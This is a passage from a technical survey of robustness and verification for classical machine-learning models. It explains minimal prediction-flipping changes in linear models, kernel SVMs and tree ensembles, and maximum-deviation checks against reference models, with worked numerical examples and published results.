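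The R-hat statistic compares the spread within each chain with the spread of all the chains pooled. It is close to 1 when the chains cover the same region. For the parameter-sensitive inputs, with four chains of 10,000 steps and the same temperature and step size as in the worked example, R-hat averaged 1.05 over the features. Since R-hat is a ratio of standard deviations, the pooled variance is about 10% larger than the variance within a typical chain. Practitioners long accepted values below 1.1, but more recent advice is to require values below 1.01. The chains had not converged by the stricter standard, so fine comparisons of feature distributions, such as the one between risky and parameter-sensitive applicants, call for caution.

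The kernel Stein discrepancy measures how far a sample is from the target density, using only the gradient of the log density. Kıral and colleagues report 0.57 for the contrastive applicants and 1.14 for the parameter-sensitive ones. They used a different kernel for each, so the figures can't be compared. Neither has a natural scale, except that a perfect match gives zero. To interpret either figure, one would need the value for a sample known to be good, or at least for the start of the chain.

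With XGBoost in the guidance function, even a perfect sample from the true density would generally not have a discrepancy of zero. Inside a box, the gradient reflects only the slope of the logistic regression, so the discrepancy leaves out the jumps at the walls. If the smoothed gradient is used instead, a perfect sample from the smoothed density would score zero, but that isn't the density the acceptance test is meant to preserve.

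None of the three checks can reveal a region that no chain has visited, which is the main danger when the disagreement region is in separate pieces. Suppose two boxes with low $G$ lie on either side of a wide gap where $G$ is higher by 1. At a temperature of 0.1, a random walk accepts a step into the gap with probability $e^{-10}$, about 1 in 22,000. A chain of 20,000 steps would probably never cross, even if every step proposed a move into the gap. Four chains that start in the same box could therefore have an R-hat of 1 and a large effective sample size but miss the other box. Starting the chains from many different real cases makes this less likely.

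## How small a change flips a prediction in each model family?

Sampling produces a population of inputs, whereas the flip distance belongs to one input. To find it, one has to solve a minimisation problem, which Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph (2016), in *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers*, write as

$$\min_{x'} \; d(x, x') \quad \text{subject to} \quad c(x') \neq c(x)$$

Here $c$ gives the label and $d$ is the chosen distance. Some methods compute the smallest distance to an input with a different label exactly, and others only bound it. The distance to any input $x'$ with a different label is an upper bound, because the nearest such input is at least as close. A lower bound requires a proof that every input within some radius keeps the original label. In *Robustness Verification of Tree-based Models*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2019) call methods that give upper bounds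 attacks and methods that give lower bounds verifiers.

### Linear models

For a linear model with score $s(x) = w \cdot x + b$ and a cutoff of 0, a change $\delta$ in the input changes the score by $w \cdot \delta$. The label flips once this cancels the original score. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, $|w \cdot \delta|$ is at most $\lVert w \rVert \lVert \delta \rVert$, and it reaches this maximum when $\delta$ points along $w$. The Euclidean flip distance is therefore

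$$\frac{|w \cdot x + b|}{\lVert w \rVert}$$

A change of exactly this size lands on the boundary, and the label flips there or just beyond it.

Other distances only change the divisor. If every feature may move by up to $t$, the score can change by at most $t$ times the sum of the absolute weights. If the features share a total budget, the best plan is to spend all of it on the feature with the largest weight. For $w = (3, 4)$, $b = -10$ and $x = (4, 2)$, the score is 10, which gives:

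| Distance | Divisor | Flip distance | Nearest boundary point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean ($L_2$) | 5 | 2 | (2.8, 0.4) |
| Largest single-feature change ($L_\infty$) | 7 | 10/7 ≈ 1.43 | (2.57, 0.57) |
| Total change ($L_1$) | 4 | 2.5 | (4, −0.5) |

Kantchelian and colleagues also use the number of features changed ($L_0$), which is 1 here because either feature can flip the label alone.

These formulas assume that the features can take any value. If the second feature can't be negative, the last boundary point in the table isn't a valid input. The smallest change that reaches the boundary is then to lower the second feature to 0 and the first by 2/3, for a total change of 2.67.

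With several classes and one linear score per class, the same formula applies to the difference between the winning score and each rival score, and the smallest result is the flip distance. An example in *Robustness Verification of Support Vector Machines* (Ranzato and Zanella, 2019) shows why the differences are needed. Three classes have scores of 3, −1 and 2 at one input and 1, −1 and 0.5 at another. The first class has the highest score at both inputs, but its scores range from 1 to 3 and those of the third class from 0.5 to 2. Because these ranges overlap, a method that bounds each score separately can't rule out a flip.

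### Kernel machines

A kernel machine's boundary is generally curved, and there is no closed formula for the nearest point on it. The usual approach is to follow the gradient of the score towards the cutoff until the label flips, then pull the input back towards $x$ for as long as the label stays flipped. The distance from $x$ to the resulting input is an upper bound on the smallest change that flips the prediction.

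A small example shows what can go wrong. Take an RBF machine with $\gamma = 1$, no constant, and two support vectors of weight 1, a positive one at 0 and a negative one at 2:

$$s(x) = e^{-x^2} - e^{-(x-2)^2}$$

The boundary is at 1, so the flip distance of $x = 0$ is 1. But $x = 0$ is near a peak of the score, where the score is 0.98 and the slope is only −0.073. Dividing the score by the size of the slope, as for a linear model, gives a step of 13.4. The label at 13.4 is negative, so 13.4 is a valid upper bound on the flip distance, and repeatedly halving the interval between 0 and 13.4 brings the bound down to 1. With many features, halving finds a crossing only along the line searched, and the boundary may be closer in another direction.

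One can derive a lower bound from the fact that a kernel is a dot product in another space, $K(x, y) = \varphi(x) \cdot \varphi(y)$, as Ranzato and Zanella recall. In that feature space the score is linear, with the weight vector $w = \sum_i \alpha_i y_i \varphi(x_i)$, whose length follows from the kernel values between support vectors:

$$\lVert w \rVert^2 = \sum_{i,j} \alpha_i \alpha_j y_i y_j K(x_i, x_j)$$

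The linear formula then gives a flip distance in feature space of at least $m = |s(x)|/\lVert w \rVert$. For the RBF kernel $\exp(-\gamma d^2)$, where $d$ is the Euclidean distance between two inputs, the squared distance between their images is

$$\lVert \varphi(x) - \varphi(x') \rVert^2 = K(x,x) + K(x',x') - 2K(x,x') = 2 - 2e^{-\gamma d^2}$$

This has to be at least $m^2$ for the label to flip, so

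$$d \geq \sqrt{\frac{-\ln(1 - m^2/2)}{\gamma}}$$

With $m = 0.5$ and $\gamma = 1$, the bound is about 0.37. If $m$ is greater than $\sqrt{2}$, no input has the other label, because two images are never that far apart.

In the example with two support vectors, $m$ is 0.70 and the bound is 0.53, about half the true distance. The bound falls short because real inputs map to a curved surface in feature space, and usually no input maps to the nearest point on the boundary there. The bound also weakens when we convert it to another distance. In an image with 784 pixels, a Euclidean bound of 0.37 guarantees only that some pixel must change by at least $0.37/\sqrt{784}$, or 0.013.

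Ranzato and Zanella's method bounds the score over a whole box of inputs around $x$. Plain interval arithmetic is often too crude because it treats each occurrence of a feature as if it could take a different value. For $x$ between −1 and 1, it gives $x - x$ a range of −2 to 2, even though it is always 0. They instead write each feature as its central value plus a shared symbol, so that repeated occurrences can cancel, and collect the remaining errors in one extra term. For a quadratic kernel with four support vectors, and a box reaching 1 unit either side of the input (5, 1), interval arithmetic bounds the score between −9.2 and 12.7, which leaves the label undecided. The refined calculation bounds it between 0.2 and 3.1, which proves that every input in the box gets the same label.

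When the method can't prove that small changes leave a nonlinear-kernel SVM's prediction the same, such a change may or may not flip it. This makes it harder to interpret the paper's finding that SVMs trained on more digits were less provably robust. The paper suggests overfitting as the cause, but more training data usually also means more support vectors, and each one adds approximation error to the calculation.

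*A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning* (2021) lists this as the only SVM verification method its authors knew of. *Evaluating robustness of support vector machines with the Lagrangian dual approach* (2023) proposed another, which handles linear, polynomial, sigmoid and RBF kernels.

### Tree ensembles: an exact search

Three stumps (trees with a single test) show why gradients fail here. Suppose they vote for the positive label when $x_1 > 2$, $x_1 > 2.1$ and $x_2 > 5$, and the majority wins. At (1.9, 6), only the last stump votes positive. Raising $x_1$ by just over 0.1 adds a second vote and flips the label, yet the gradient of the vote count is zero. The count doesn't measure the distance to a flip either, since it is also 1 at (−100, 6), where $x_1$ would have to rise by just over 102. Blurring the score, as the sampler does, gives a search some direction but doesn't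 make the result exact.

For a single decision tree, the smallest change that flips a prediction is easy to compute. Chen and colleagues find the box of inputs that reaches each leaf, measure the distance from $x$ to every box with a different label, and take the minimum. This takes time proportional to the size of the tree.

In an ensemble, the trees' boxes overlap in a huge number of combinations. Kantchelian and colleagues let an optimisation program choose among them. The program has a variable for each test in the ensemble, equal to 1 if $x'$ passes the test and 0 otherwise. For the three stumps and total change, it is

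$$\begin{aligned} \text{minimise} \quad & 0.1\,p_1 + 0.1\,p_2 + (1 - p_3) \\ \text{subject to} \quad & p_2 \leq p_1, \quad p_1 + p_2 + p_3 \geq 2 \end{aligned}$$

The first constraint keeps the tests consistent, since no input can exceed 2.1 without exceeding 2. The second requires a positive majority. The objective adds up how far each feature moves from its current value: 0.1 to pass 2, another 0.1 to pass 2.1, and 1 to bring $x_2$ down to 5. The solution is $p = (1, 0, 1)$, with a total distance of 0.1.

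Deeper trees also need a variable for each leaf. Take a tree whose root test is $p_0$. Inputs that pass it face a second test $p_1$, which leads to leaf $l_1$ if they pass and $l_2$ if they fail. Inputs that fail the root test end in $l_3$ or $l_4$. The constraints include

$$l_1 + l_2 + l_3 + l_4 = 1, \qquad l_1 + l_2 = p_0, \qquad l_1 \leq p_1 \leq 1 - l_2$$

If $p_0 = p_1 = 1$, these constraints force $l_2 = 0$ and therefore $l_1 = 1$, which marks the leaf that such an input reaches. The score of $x'$ is the sum of each leaf's value times its variable, and a final constraint puts this sum on the other side of the cutoff. Because some variables must be whole numbers and every expression is linear, this is a mixed-integer linear program, for which commercial solvers exist.

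The program can also include rules about the features. For example, if a customer's region is coded as several yes/no features, a constraint that exactly one of them equals 1 prevents the solver from returning a customer who lives in two regions.

Solving the program can take exponential time. Kantchelian and colleagues prove that even finding some input with a positive score is NP-complete, which means that a proposed input can be checked quickly but nobody knows a method that always finds one in polynomial time. Their proof starts from the problem of finding true/false values that satisfy a list of clauses, and turns it into an ensemble. Each clause becomes a small tree that outputs 1 if the clause holds and minus the number of clauses if it doesn't, so the total is positive only if every clause holds. In trained ensembles, finding an input with the other label is usually easier, because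 some training case already has it. The distance to that case is an upper bound on the smallest change that flips the prediction, and the hard part is showing that no closer input flips it.

### Bounds from overlapping leaves

Chen and colleagues turn the same problem into a graph problem. Each leaf of each tree is a node, and an edge joins two leaves of different trees if their boxes overlap. A clique is a set of nodes that are all joined to one another. *Versatile Verification of Tree Ensembles* (2020) explains that a clique with one leaf from every tree corresponds exactly to a combination of leaves that some input reaches. This works because if every pair in a group of boxes overlaps, all the boxes share a common point, which isn't true of circles, for example.

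The test for whether changing each feature by up to $\epsilon$ can flip the label uses only the leaves within that range of $x$. For the three stumps at (1.9, 6) with $\epsilon = 0.05$, only one leaf per stump remains, so the label can't change. With $\epsilon = 0.15$, the leaf $x_1 > 2$ comes into range and completes a clique with two positive votes. Chen and colleagues repeat this test in a binary search over $\epsilon$.

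For $K$ trees with at most $n$ leaves each and $d$ features, listing all the cliques takes time of order $n^K$ or $(2Kn)^d$, whichever is smaller. With two or three features, this is manageable even for many trees. Otherwise, Chen and colleagues merge the trees in small groups, list the cliques within each group, and add up the most extreme value each group can reach. These values may come from leaves that no single input can reach together, so the sum can overstate how far the score can move, and the computed flip distance is a lower bound. Merging the groups further tightens this bound, which is valid whenever the merging stops.

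The next table shows some of their results for gradient-boosted trees, with every feature scaled between 0 and 1. The distances are averages of the largest single-feature change, and the times are per input.

| Dataset | Attack (upper bound) | Exact | Clique method (lower bound) | Time, exact | Time, clique |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 0.221 | 0.210 | 0.208 | 0.012 s | 0.001 s |
| Diabetes | 0.064 | 0.049 | 0.042 | 0.061 s | 0.018 s |
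| Digits, 2 against 6 | 0.152 | 0.057 | 0.046 | 23 s | 0.6 s |
| HIGGS (particle physics) | 0.015 | 0.0028 | 0.0022 | 68 min | 1.3 s |
| Web spam | 0.027 | 0.00076 | 0.0005 | 47 s | 0.4 s |

The clique method comes within about a third of the exact value in every row. The attack, which uses only the model's predicted labels, does well on the breast cancer dataset but overstates the flip distance for web spam by a factor of 35. An upper bound from a heuristic search can therefore make a very fragile model look quite stable.

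Another option is to train ensembles that are easier to verify. In *Verifiable Boosted Tree Ensembles* (2024), Calzavara, Lucchese and colleagues require that any two trees that test the same feature use thresholds more than $2k$ apart, where $k$ is the largest change to guard against. A change of up to $k$ in that feature can then cross a threshold in at most one of the trees. The stumps at 2 and 2.1 would meet this condition only for $k$ below 0.05.

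If $k$ limits the change to each feature separately, one can find the most damaging leaf within reach in each tree and add up the damage, which takes polynomial time. If $k$ limits the total or Euclidean change, the trees share one budget. Choosing which trees to attack then resembles the knapsack problem, and Calzavara and colleagues prove that it remains NP-hard. But they also give an algorithm for these distances that is fast in practice, and report speedups of up to a hundredfold over verifiers for ordinary ensembles.

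### Faster searches without a guarantee

When the exact program is too slow, Kantchelian and colleagues use a greedy search to look for a good upper bound on the smallest change that flips the prediction. The search changes one feature at a time, always choosing the change that moves the score furthest towards the cutoff. The simple way to find that change is to try every threshold in the ensemble and rerun all the trees each time.

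Their faster method, symbolic prediction, traces all inputs that differ from $x in at most one feature through each tree at once. At every test, it follows each branch that such an input could take and narrows the range of the changed feature accordingly. It abandons a branch if reaching it would require changing two features. At each leaf, it records which feature has changed, the range of values that leads there and the effect on the tree's output. Adding these effects over all the trees gives the best single change. Kantchelian and colleagues call this an exponential improvement over the simple method, but by their own formulas both methods take polynomial time. For 1,000 trees of depth 4, the formulas suggest a speedup of a few hundred times.

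The greedy search can get stuck. For example, if a tree adds to the score only when two features are both high, and both are low, raising either one alone doesn't change what the tree adds.

Bilstra (2021), in *FATE*, used a fuzzer, a software-testing tool that feeds a program huge numbers of randomly altered inputs and keeps those that reach new parts of the code. Bilstra translated tree ensembles into C++ and gave the fuzzer a custom way to alter inputs based on the trees' thresholds and the training data. On datasets other than images, the flips it found were within one percentage point of the best existing attack. But Bilstra got better results without the fuzzer, by running the same alterations in a simple loop that keeps one current input and replaces it whenever an altered copy does better. This is likely because a fuzzer keeps inputs that reach a new leaf, whether or not that leaf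 brings the label closer to flipping.

### The families compared on handwritten digits

Kantchelian and colleagues compared the families on images of handwritten 2s and 6s, each with 784 pixels scaled from 0 to 1. They trained the models on 11,876 images and measured flip distances for 100 test images that every model classified correctly. The nonlinear models were about equally accurate. On 1,990 test images, boosted trees and an RBF SVM each had an error of 0.25% and a random forest 0.20%, a difference of one image. Two logistic regressions had an error of 1.5%.

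The tree ensembles' predictions were the easiest to flip under all four distances, and the RBF SVM's appeared to be the hardest. Of the two logistic regressions, the one trained to use few pixels was more fragile, which Kantchelian and colleagues attribute to its large weights on those pixels.

The distances for the trees and the linear models are exact, so their order is certain for these models and images. The SVM's distances are upper bounds from a gradient search, so the true ones could be smaller. Later work on all ten digits largely removes this doubt. Ranzato and Zanella tested an RBF SVM on 100 images of digits and proved that no change of up to 0.03 per pixel flips any image it classified correctly. For ordinary boosted trees, Chen and colleagues found an exact average flip distance of 0.011. The two studies used different images and settings, but the lower bound for the SVM is almost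 three times the average for the trees.

This ranking depends on the training method. Chen and colleagues also tested boosted trees trained by choosing each split to perform well under the worst small change to the inputs. On the ten digits, these trees had an average flip distance of 0.264, 24 times that of the ordinary boosted trees.

Kantchelian and colleagues had earlier tried to make tree models harder to fool through adversarial boosting. Boosting adds trees one at a time, each correcting the errors of those before it. In every round, they used symbolic prediction to alter each training image in up to 28 pixels so that the current model did as badly as possible on it, then added the altered images to the training data with their correct labels. After 1,000 rounds, the model had been trained on more than 11 million altered images, and its test error had fallen from 0.25% to 0.20%.

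The hardened model seemed more robust than even the SVM when measured by the number of pixels one has to change, but it was more fragile than the original boosted trees by the other three distances. The evidence for the harm is stronger than the evidence for the benefit. The exact program was still running after a day on the hardened model, so its reported distances come from the best flips found in an hour and are only upper bounds. For the other three distances, these bounds are below the original model's exact distances, so the true distances must be too. For the number of pixels, the bound is above the SVM's distance, but a flip that changes fewer pixels may exist.

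Training the model against changes of any size to a few pixels gave it no protection against small changes spread over many pixels. Anyone hardening a model therefore has to decide first which changes are likely to occur.

### Questions about the whole input space

One can also ask whether a model has any fragile inputs at all, rather than starting the search from a given input. The most extreme case is an input that produces an exact tie. In *Explaining Random Forests using Bipolar Argumentation and Markov Networks*, Potyka, Yin and Toni (2022) study forests in which each tree casts one vote. They prove that deciding whether such a forest has a tied input is NP-complete, even if all features are yes/no and no tree has more than four leaves. Counting the tied inputs is #P-complete, and it is at least as hard as deciding whether one exists because the count also answers that question.

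With two classes, an odd number of trees prevents ties, though a one-vote majority can be just as easy to overturn. There is no such simple fix for three or more classes. The result concerns the worst case, and many real forests may be easy to check. But finding no tied inputs by sampling is weak evidence that none exist.

*Data-Aware and Scalable Sensitivity Analysis for Decision Tree Ensembles* (Varshney, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) defines a tree ensemble as sensitive to a set of features if two inputs anywhere in the input space differ only in those features and get different labels. The definition can also require a minimum gap between the two inputs' predicted probabilities. If the set contains only a person's sex, for example, such a pair is evidence of discrimination. Parameter sensitivity instead concerns changes to the model while the input stays the same.

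Varshney and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-hard even for stumps and a single feature. In their proof, the feature can flip the label exactly when some of a list of numbers add up to a target, so deciding whether it can means solving the subset-sum problem. Suppose the numbers are 3, 5 and 8 and the target is 11. Each number gets a yes/no feature and a stump that adds the number to the score if the feature is on. The feature under test adds −11.5 when it is off and −10.5 when it is on. With 3 and 8 switched on, the score is −0.5 or 0.5 depending on this feature, so it flips the label. If the target is 12 instead, no combination reaches it, and the feature never flips the label for any input.

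Practical methods have improved quickly. In 2025, *Sensitivity Verification for Additive Decision Tree Ensembles* encoded the problem as constraints on yes/no variables. Varshney and colleagues returned to mixed-integer programming with a tighter encoding, and report that their method is about ten times faster than earlier ones and handles up to 800 trees of depth 8. They also steer the search towards the training data, because without this, some of the input pairs it found were meaningless blobs instead of digits.

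A single pair of inputs can show that a model is sensitive but not how widespread the problem is. *Quantifying Sensitivity for Tree Ensembles* (Naik, Garg and colleagues, 2026) therefore counts the boxes of the input space from which a change in the chosen features can move the score by more than a given amount. The count is approximate, with a guaranteed bound on the error. In tests on ensembles of 10 to 100 trees, regularisation (a training penalty on complexity) lowered the count.

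Distance here is the number of thresholds a change crosses. The three stumps divide the space into six boxes, and in four of them crossing one threshold of $x_1$ can flip the label. One of these four is the narrow strip where $x_1$ is between 2 and 2.1 and $x_2$ is above 5, which counts as much as the unbounded region to its left. The count therefore describes the ensemble's structure better than it describes the share of real cases at risk.

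### What can one compare across families?

A flip distance depends on the units of the features. If we record the second feature of the linear example in hundredths, its value becomes 200 and its weight 0.04. Every label stays the same, but the Euclidean flip distance rises from 2 to 3.33. For a kernel machine, rescaling the features before training also changes the model, because the kernel measures similarity differently. The only measure unaffected by units is the number of features that must change.

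Comparisons on digit images are fairly clean because pixels share a natural scale, which income and age do not. Scaling each feature to run from 0 to 1, as Chen and colleagues do, treats a change across 5% of the range as equally large for every feature, and one extreme income can make ordinary differences in income look tiny. A yes/no feature can only change by 1, so if the distance is the largest single-feature change, flipping one such feature gives the same distance as flipping all of them.

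The dataset matters as much as the family. In the table above, the exact average flip distance for boosted trees is 0.210 on breast cancer and 0.0028 on HIGGS, a 75-fold difference, so boosted trees have no typical flip distance. A fair comparison between families needs the same inputs, scaling and distance measure, and must account for which figures are exact. If one model has only an upper bound and another only a lower bound, their order is certain only when the upper bound is smaller than the lower bound.

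## How is the largest disagreement between two models found?

A sampler can return thousands of inputs on which two models disagree without showing how large the disagreement can get. The maximum deviation of Wei and colleagues measures this directly:

$$\max_{x \in C} D(f(x), f_0(x))$$

Here $f$ is the model being assessed, $f_0$ is a reference model regarded as safe, and $D$ measures the gap between their scores. The certification set $C$ contains every input the model could receive.

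The reference model doesn't have to come from machine learning. A lender could use an industry credit score, and a hospital could use CHADS2, a simple points system for stroke risk. Engineers could use a decision tree that they have checked against their knowledge of a process. In the United States, the maker of a medical device can seek a new approval for a modified version or show that it is substantially equivalent to the approved one. A small maximum deviation would be evidence of equivalence. The comparison can't reveal mistakes that both models share, because their deviation is zero where they make the same mistake.

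The certification set excludes impossible inputs but not unlikely ones. For example, it includes a body temperature of 27°C, and if a model was trained only on men, the set can include women. The set can be the whole input space, or all inputs within a radius $r$ of some case in a dataset. If $r = 0$, it is the dataset itself. Wei and colleagues deliberately leave out probabilities because harmful outputs often come from inputs that nobody anticipated. The drawback is that the largest disagreement may occur at an input that nobody will ever submit.

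To decide which model to believe, an expert needs to see the input where the two models disagree most, as well as the size of that disagreement (0.4, say). Wei and colleagues therefore give the maximising input as much weight as the maximum.

### Deviation in score and disagreement in label

Take two linear models with two features between 0 and 1 and a cutoff of 0.5:

$$f = 0.2 + 0.5x_1 - 0.3x_2, \qquad f_0 = 0.1 + 0.2x_1 + 0.1x_2$$

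The difference between the two models is $0.1 + 0.3x_1 - 0.4x_2$. It is largest when $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 0$, and smallest when $x_1 = 0$ and $x_2 = 1$.

| Input | $f$ | $f_0$ | $f - f_0$ | Labels ($f$, $f_0$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 1, 0 |
| (0, 1) | −0.1 | 0.2 | −0.3 | 0, 0 |
| (1, 0.6) | 0.52 | 0.36 | 0.16 | 1, 0 |
| (1, 1) | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 | 0, 0 |

The maximum deviation is 0.4 at (1, 0), where the labels differ. The labels agree at (0, 1), where the deviation is 0.3, but differ at (1, 0.6), where it is 0.16. The reference's score never exceeds 0.4 in this square, so the labels differ wherever $f$ exceeds 0.5. This region is a triangle in the corner at (1, 0) that covers 13% of the square.

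A bound on the deviation limits where labels can differ. If the scores are never more than 0.05 apart, the new model can change a label only where the reference score is between 0.45 and 0.55. But to find label disagreements, it is better to search for them directly, by maximising the smaller of $f - 0.5$ and $0.5 - f_0$, then swapping the models and repeating. For linear models on a box, each search is a linear program, which solvers handle quickly. If neither search finds a positive value, the models give the same label everywhere in the box, except possibly at exact ties.

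The direction of the gap can matter too. In the example, $f$ is at most 0.4 above the reference and at most 0.3 below it, and a lender may care much more about one of these figures than the other. *Worst-case Nonlinear Regression with Error Bounds* (2026) computes separate maxima for an approximation's errors in each direction over a whole set of inputs.

### Two trees, and models that add up features

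The maximum deviation between two decision trees is the largest difference in value between a leaf of one and a leaf of the other that overlap within the certification set. Suppose $f$ gives 0.2 up to $x_1 = 0.5$ and 0.8 above it, and $f_0$ gives 0.3 up to $x_1 = 0.6$ and 0.9 above it. The most different values are 0.2 and 0.9, but no input reaches both leaves. The maximum deviation is 0.5, which occurs for $x_1$ between 0.5 and 0.6, where $f$ gives 0.8 and $f_0$ gives 0.3. Trees with 8 and 50 leaves have at most 400 pairs to check.

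Linear models belong to a wider class, the generalised additive models:

$$f(x) = g^{-1}\left(\sum_j f_j(x_j)\right)$$

Each feature has its own function $f_j$, which can be a curve or a series of steps, and $g^{-1}$ (the sigmoid in logistic regression) converts the sum of these functions into the output. If the reference is a tree, its output is constant within each leaf, so the largest deviation in a leaf occurs where the sum is highest or lowest. When every feature has its own range, one can find these extremes one feature at a time. A reference tree with eight leaves requires 16 calculations, one maximum and one minimum per leaf, and the work grows linearly with the number of features.

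If both models are additive, their difference is also additive, so the same method works as long as $D$ depends only on the difference between the sums. For two logistic regressions, this means measuring the deviation in log-odds (the score before the sigmoid), which can be uninformative. For example, the two logistic models in the first section, with scores $3(x-2)$ and $3(x-4)$, differ by 6 in log-odds at every input, but their probabilities differ by about 0.9 at $x = 3$ and by only 0.05 at $x = 1$ or $x = 5$. Wei and colleagues leave open which other assumptions would keep the problem easy for two additive models.

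### Tree ensembles: closing in from both sides

Wei and colleagues compare an ensemble with a reference tree using the same graph of overlapping leaves used to verify a single ensemble. The search picks one leaf from each tree in turn, keeping only leaves that overlap all those already chosen. A complete choice gives a lower bound on the maximum deviation, because some input attains that deviation. For an incomplete choice, the search gets an upper bound by taking the most extreme compatible leaf from each remaining tree, without checking whether these leaves overlap one another. They adapt this technique from *Versatile Verification of Tree Ensembles*.

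Suppose the reference gives 0.2 throughout one of its leaves and a forest averages two trees. Tree A gives 0.9 if $x_1 > 0.7$ and 0.1 otherwise. Tree B gives 0.8 if $x_1 \leq 0.4$ and 0.3 otherwise. The two highest leaves average 0.85, so the first upper bound on the deviation is 0.65, although no input reaches both leaves. If the search picks A's leaf with 0.9, only B's leaf with 0.3 overlaps it. Their average is 0.6, so a deviation of 0.4 is attainable, and this is the lower bound. A's other leaf allows an average of at most 0.45, or a deviation of 0.25, so the search can skip it. The upper bound is now also 0.4, which is therefore the largest deviation in this reference leaf.

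The search has to treat deviations above and below the reference separately. If it took the leaf furthest from the reference in each tree, it might combine a very high leaf with a very low one. Their average could be close to the reference, and the result would no longer be an upper bound.

If the reference is an ensemble too, one can subtract its trees from those of the first:

$$F(x) - F_0(x) = \sum_m h_m(x) - \sum_k h^0_k(x)$$

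The difference between two tree ensembles is also a sum of trees, so the same kind of search works, though it has more trees to combine. For boosted classifiers, the result is a gap in log-odds.

The number of combinations can still grow exponentially. Wei and colleagues stopped each search in their experiments after two hours and kept the best bounds found by then. The true maximum lies between these bounds no matter how early the search stops.

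### Searching without looking inside

For any other model, one can query both models on an input and use the result to choose the next input. Wei and colleagues do this with methods for bandit problems, in which a player divides a limited number of trials among options with unknown rewards. These methods split the input space into regions and make more queries in those that look likely to contain a large disagreement. The theory behind the methods bounds the regret, which is the difference between the largest disagreement that exists and the largest one found.

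If both models are smooth within a small number of known pieces, the regret after $q$ queries shrinks at least as fast as

$$\left(\frac{\pi}{q}\right)^{\beta/(d+2\beta)}$$

up to a constant. Here $\pi$ is the number of pieces, $d$ is the number of features and $\beta$ describes the smoothness, with $\beta = 1$ for a function of bounded slope. Wei and colleagues use this to argue that interpretable models are easier to check, since one can read the pieces off a small tree. With no knowledge of the pieces, the guarantee is generally weaker.

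Even the better guarantee is of little use with many features. For $\beta = 1$, halving the bound takes 16 times as many queries with two features, and $2^{25}$ (about 34 million) times as many with the 23 features of the FICO credit data. A search may do far better than this worst case, but the largest deviation it finds is only a lower bound on the maximum.

### Mortgages, incomes and loans

Wei and colleagues tested the approach on three datasets, each time with an eight-leaf decision tree as the reference. The first was a sample of 2018 US mortgage applications, nearly 93% of which were approved. They compared the tree with an Explainable Boosting Machine (EBM), an additive model with a step function for each feature. Balanced accuracy, the average of a model's accuracies on approved and rejected applications, was 70.9% for the tree and about 72% for the EBM.

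The EBM's probability of approval was furthest above the tree's for applicants whose debt payments exceeded 52% of income and who had requested preapproval. The tree gives all applicants with that much debt a low probability, while the EBM gives the preapproval request a large positive weight. One such applicant was in the test set, so this disagreement doesn't depend on invented inputs. Wei and colleagues suggest that an expert might agree with the tree's prediction.

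The largest gap in the opposite direction occurred in a leaf where the tree gives every applicant a probability of 0.652. The table shows the test-set applicant with the largest gap, and the values the search found when each feature could move further from a real case.

| Feature | Test set only | Radius 0.4 to 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Debt payments as a share of income | 46% | 52% |
| Loan as a share of property value | 95% | 100–101% |
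| Property value | $415,000 | $120,000 |
| Income | $77,000 | at most $28,500 |

Every change makes the application weaker, so the EBM sensibly gives it a lower probability. Any fault here lies with the reference tree, which treats quite different applicants alike. The two mortgage examples are good evidence that the size of a deviation does not measure how dangerous it is.

A third example comes from the Adult Income data, where models predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. As the radius grew, the search settled on people with capital losses between $1,598 and $1,759. The EBM's function for this feature dips sharply in that range, although people who report capital losses usually have high incomes. Wei and colleagues think the dip may be an artefact. Plotting each feature's function could also have revealed it, but the search found it directly.

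The effect of model size depended on the data and the type of model. On Adult Income, the maximum deviation was 0.114 for trees with 9 or 10 leaves and remained moderate up to 26 leaves. On the mortgage data, it was small at 10 leaves and then rose quickly. For logistic regression, it grew with the sum of the absolute weights, though larger weights often did not improve accuracy. On Adult Income, accuracy was 85.2% both when this sum was 12.9 and when it was 79.1, so a practitioner could choose the smaller weights without losing test accuracy. Giving the EBM finer steps had little effect on the maximum deviation because this changes the resolution of its functions more than their range.

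For random forests on Adult Income, the upper bound fell as the number of trees increased, and on the Lending Club loan data it stayed around 0.7. Wei and colleagues' conclusion that the maximum deviation doesn't increase with the number of trees goes slightly beyond this evidence, because the true maximum can rise while the upper bound falls. The lower bounds don't establish it either, because complete combinations of leaves became harder to find in larger forests. The results do show that a forest with hundreds of trees need not have a larger maximum deviation than a small one.

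Enlarging the certification set raised the maximum deviation for logistic regression and the EBM, so their largest deviations lay outside the test set. Both maxima also jumped at a radius of 1, where the search can first change a person's occupation or marital status. On the mortgage data, the maxima for single trees and forests stayed constant as the radius grew, probably because the test set already contained cases in the leaves where the models differ most.

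A larger set also includes stranger inputs. On the Lending Club data, logistic regression and the tree disagreed most at an income of $100 and a debt-to-income ratio of 999%. The Adult Income search produced combinations that Wei and colleagues consider impossible, such as a person recorded as both female and a husband, though these features contributed little to the deviation.

### What sampling shows that a maximum can't

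A completed exact search guarantees that no input in the certification set has a larger deviation than the one it finds. But it returns a single input, or a box of inputs with the same outputs, and doesn't measure how much of the input space the models disagree on. In the unit square, it finds the corner (1, 0) but not the share of the square where the labels differ, which is 13%. We could estimate that share to within about two percentage points with 1,000 uniform draws.

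Uniform draws are much worse at finding the maximum. Only about 1% of the square has a deviation above 0.35, so 100 draws would miss this area about a third of the time. Sampling with a density proportional to $\exp(|f - f_0|/\tau)$ does better because it favours large deviations, but at a low temperature $\tau$ the average draw still falls below the maximum by about $\tau$ per feature. At $\tau = 0.01$, the average deviation is therefore 0.38, compared with a maximum of 0.4. With 23 features that all affect the difference as strongly, the average draw would be 0.23 below the maximum.

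If 1,000 uniform draws produce no label disagreement, the models probably disagree on less than 0.3% of the space, but that region may still contain a large deviation.

One can also try to compute the probability of disagreement exactly. *Probabilistic ML Verification via Weighted Model Integration* (2024) does this for a neural network and a random forest meant to approximate it, in a small neighbourhood of each of 100 test cases. It sorts the neighbourhoods into those with no disagreement, those where the probability of disagreement is below 0.1, and those where it is higher. This is more informative than finding the largest disagreement, but it takes a lot of computation, and the task remained very challenging even with a forest of eight trees.

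### Proving that two models agree

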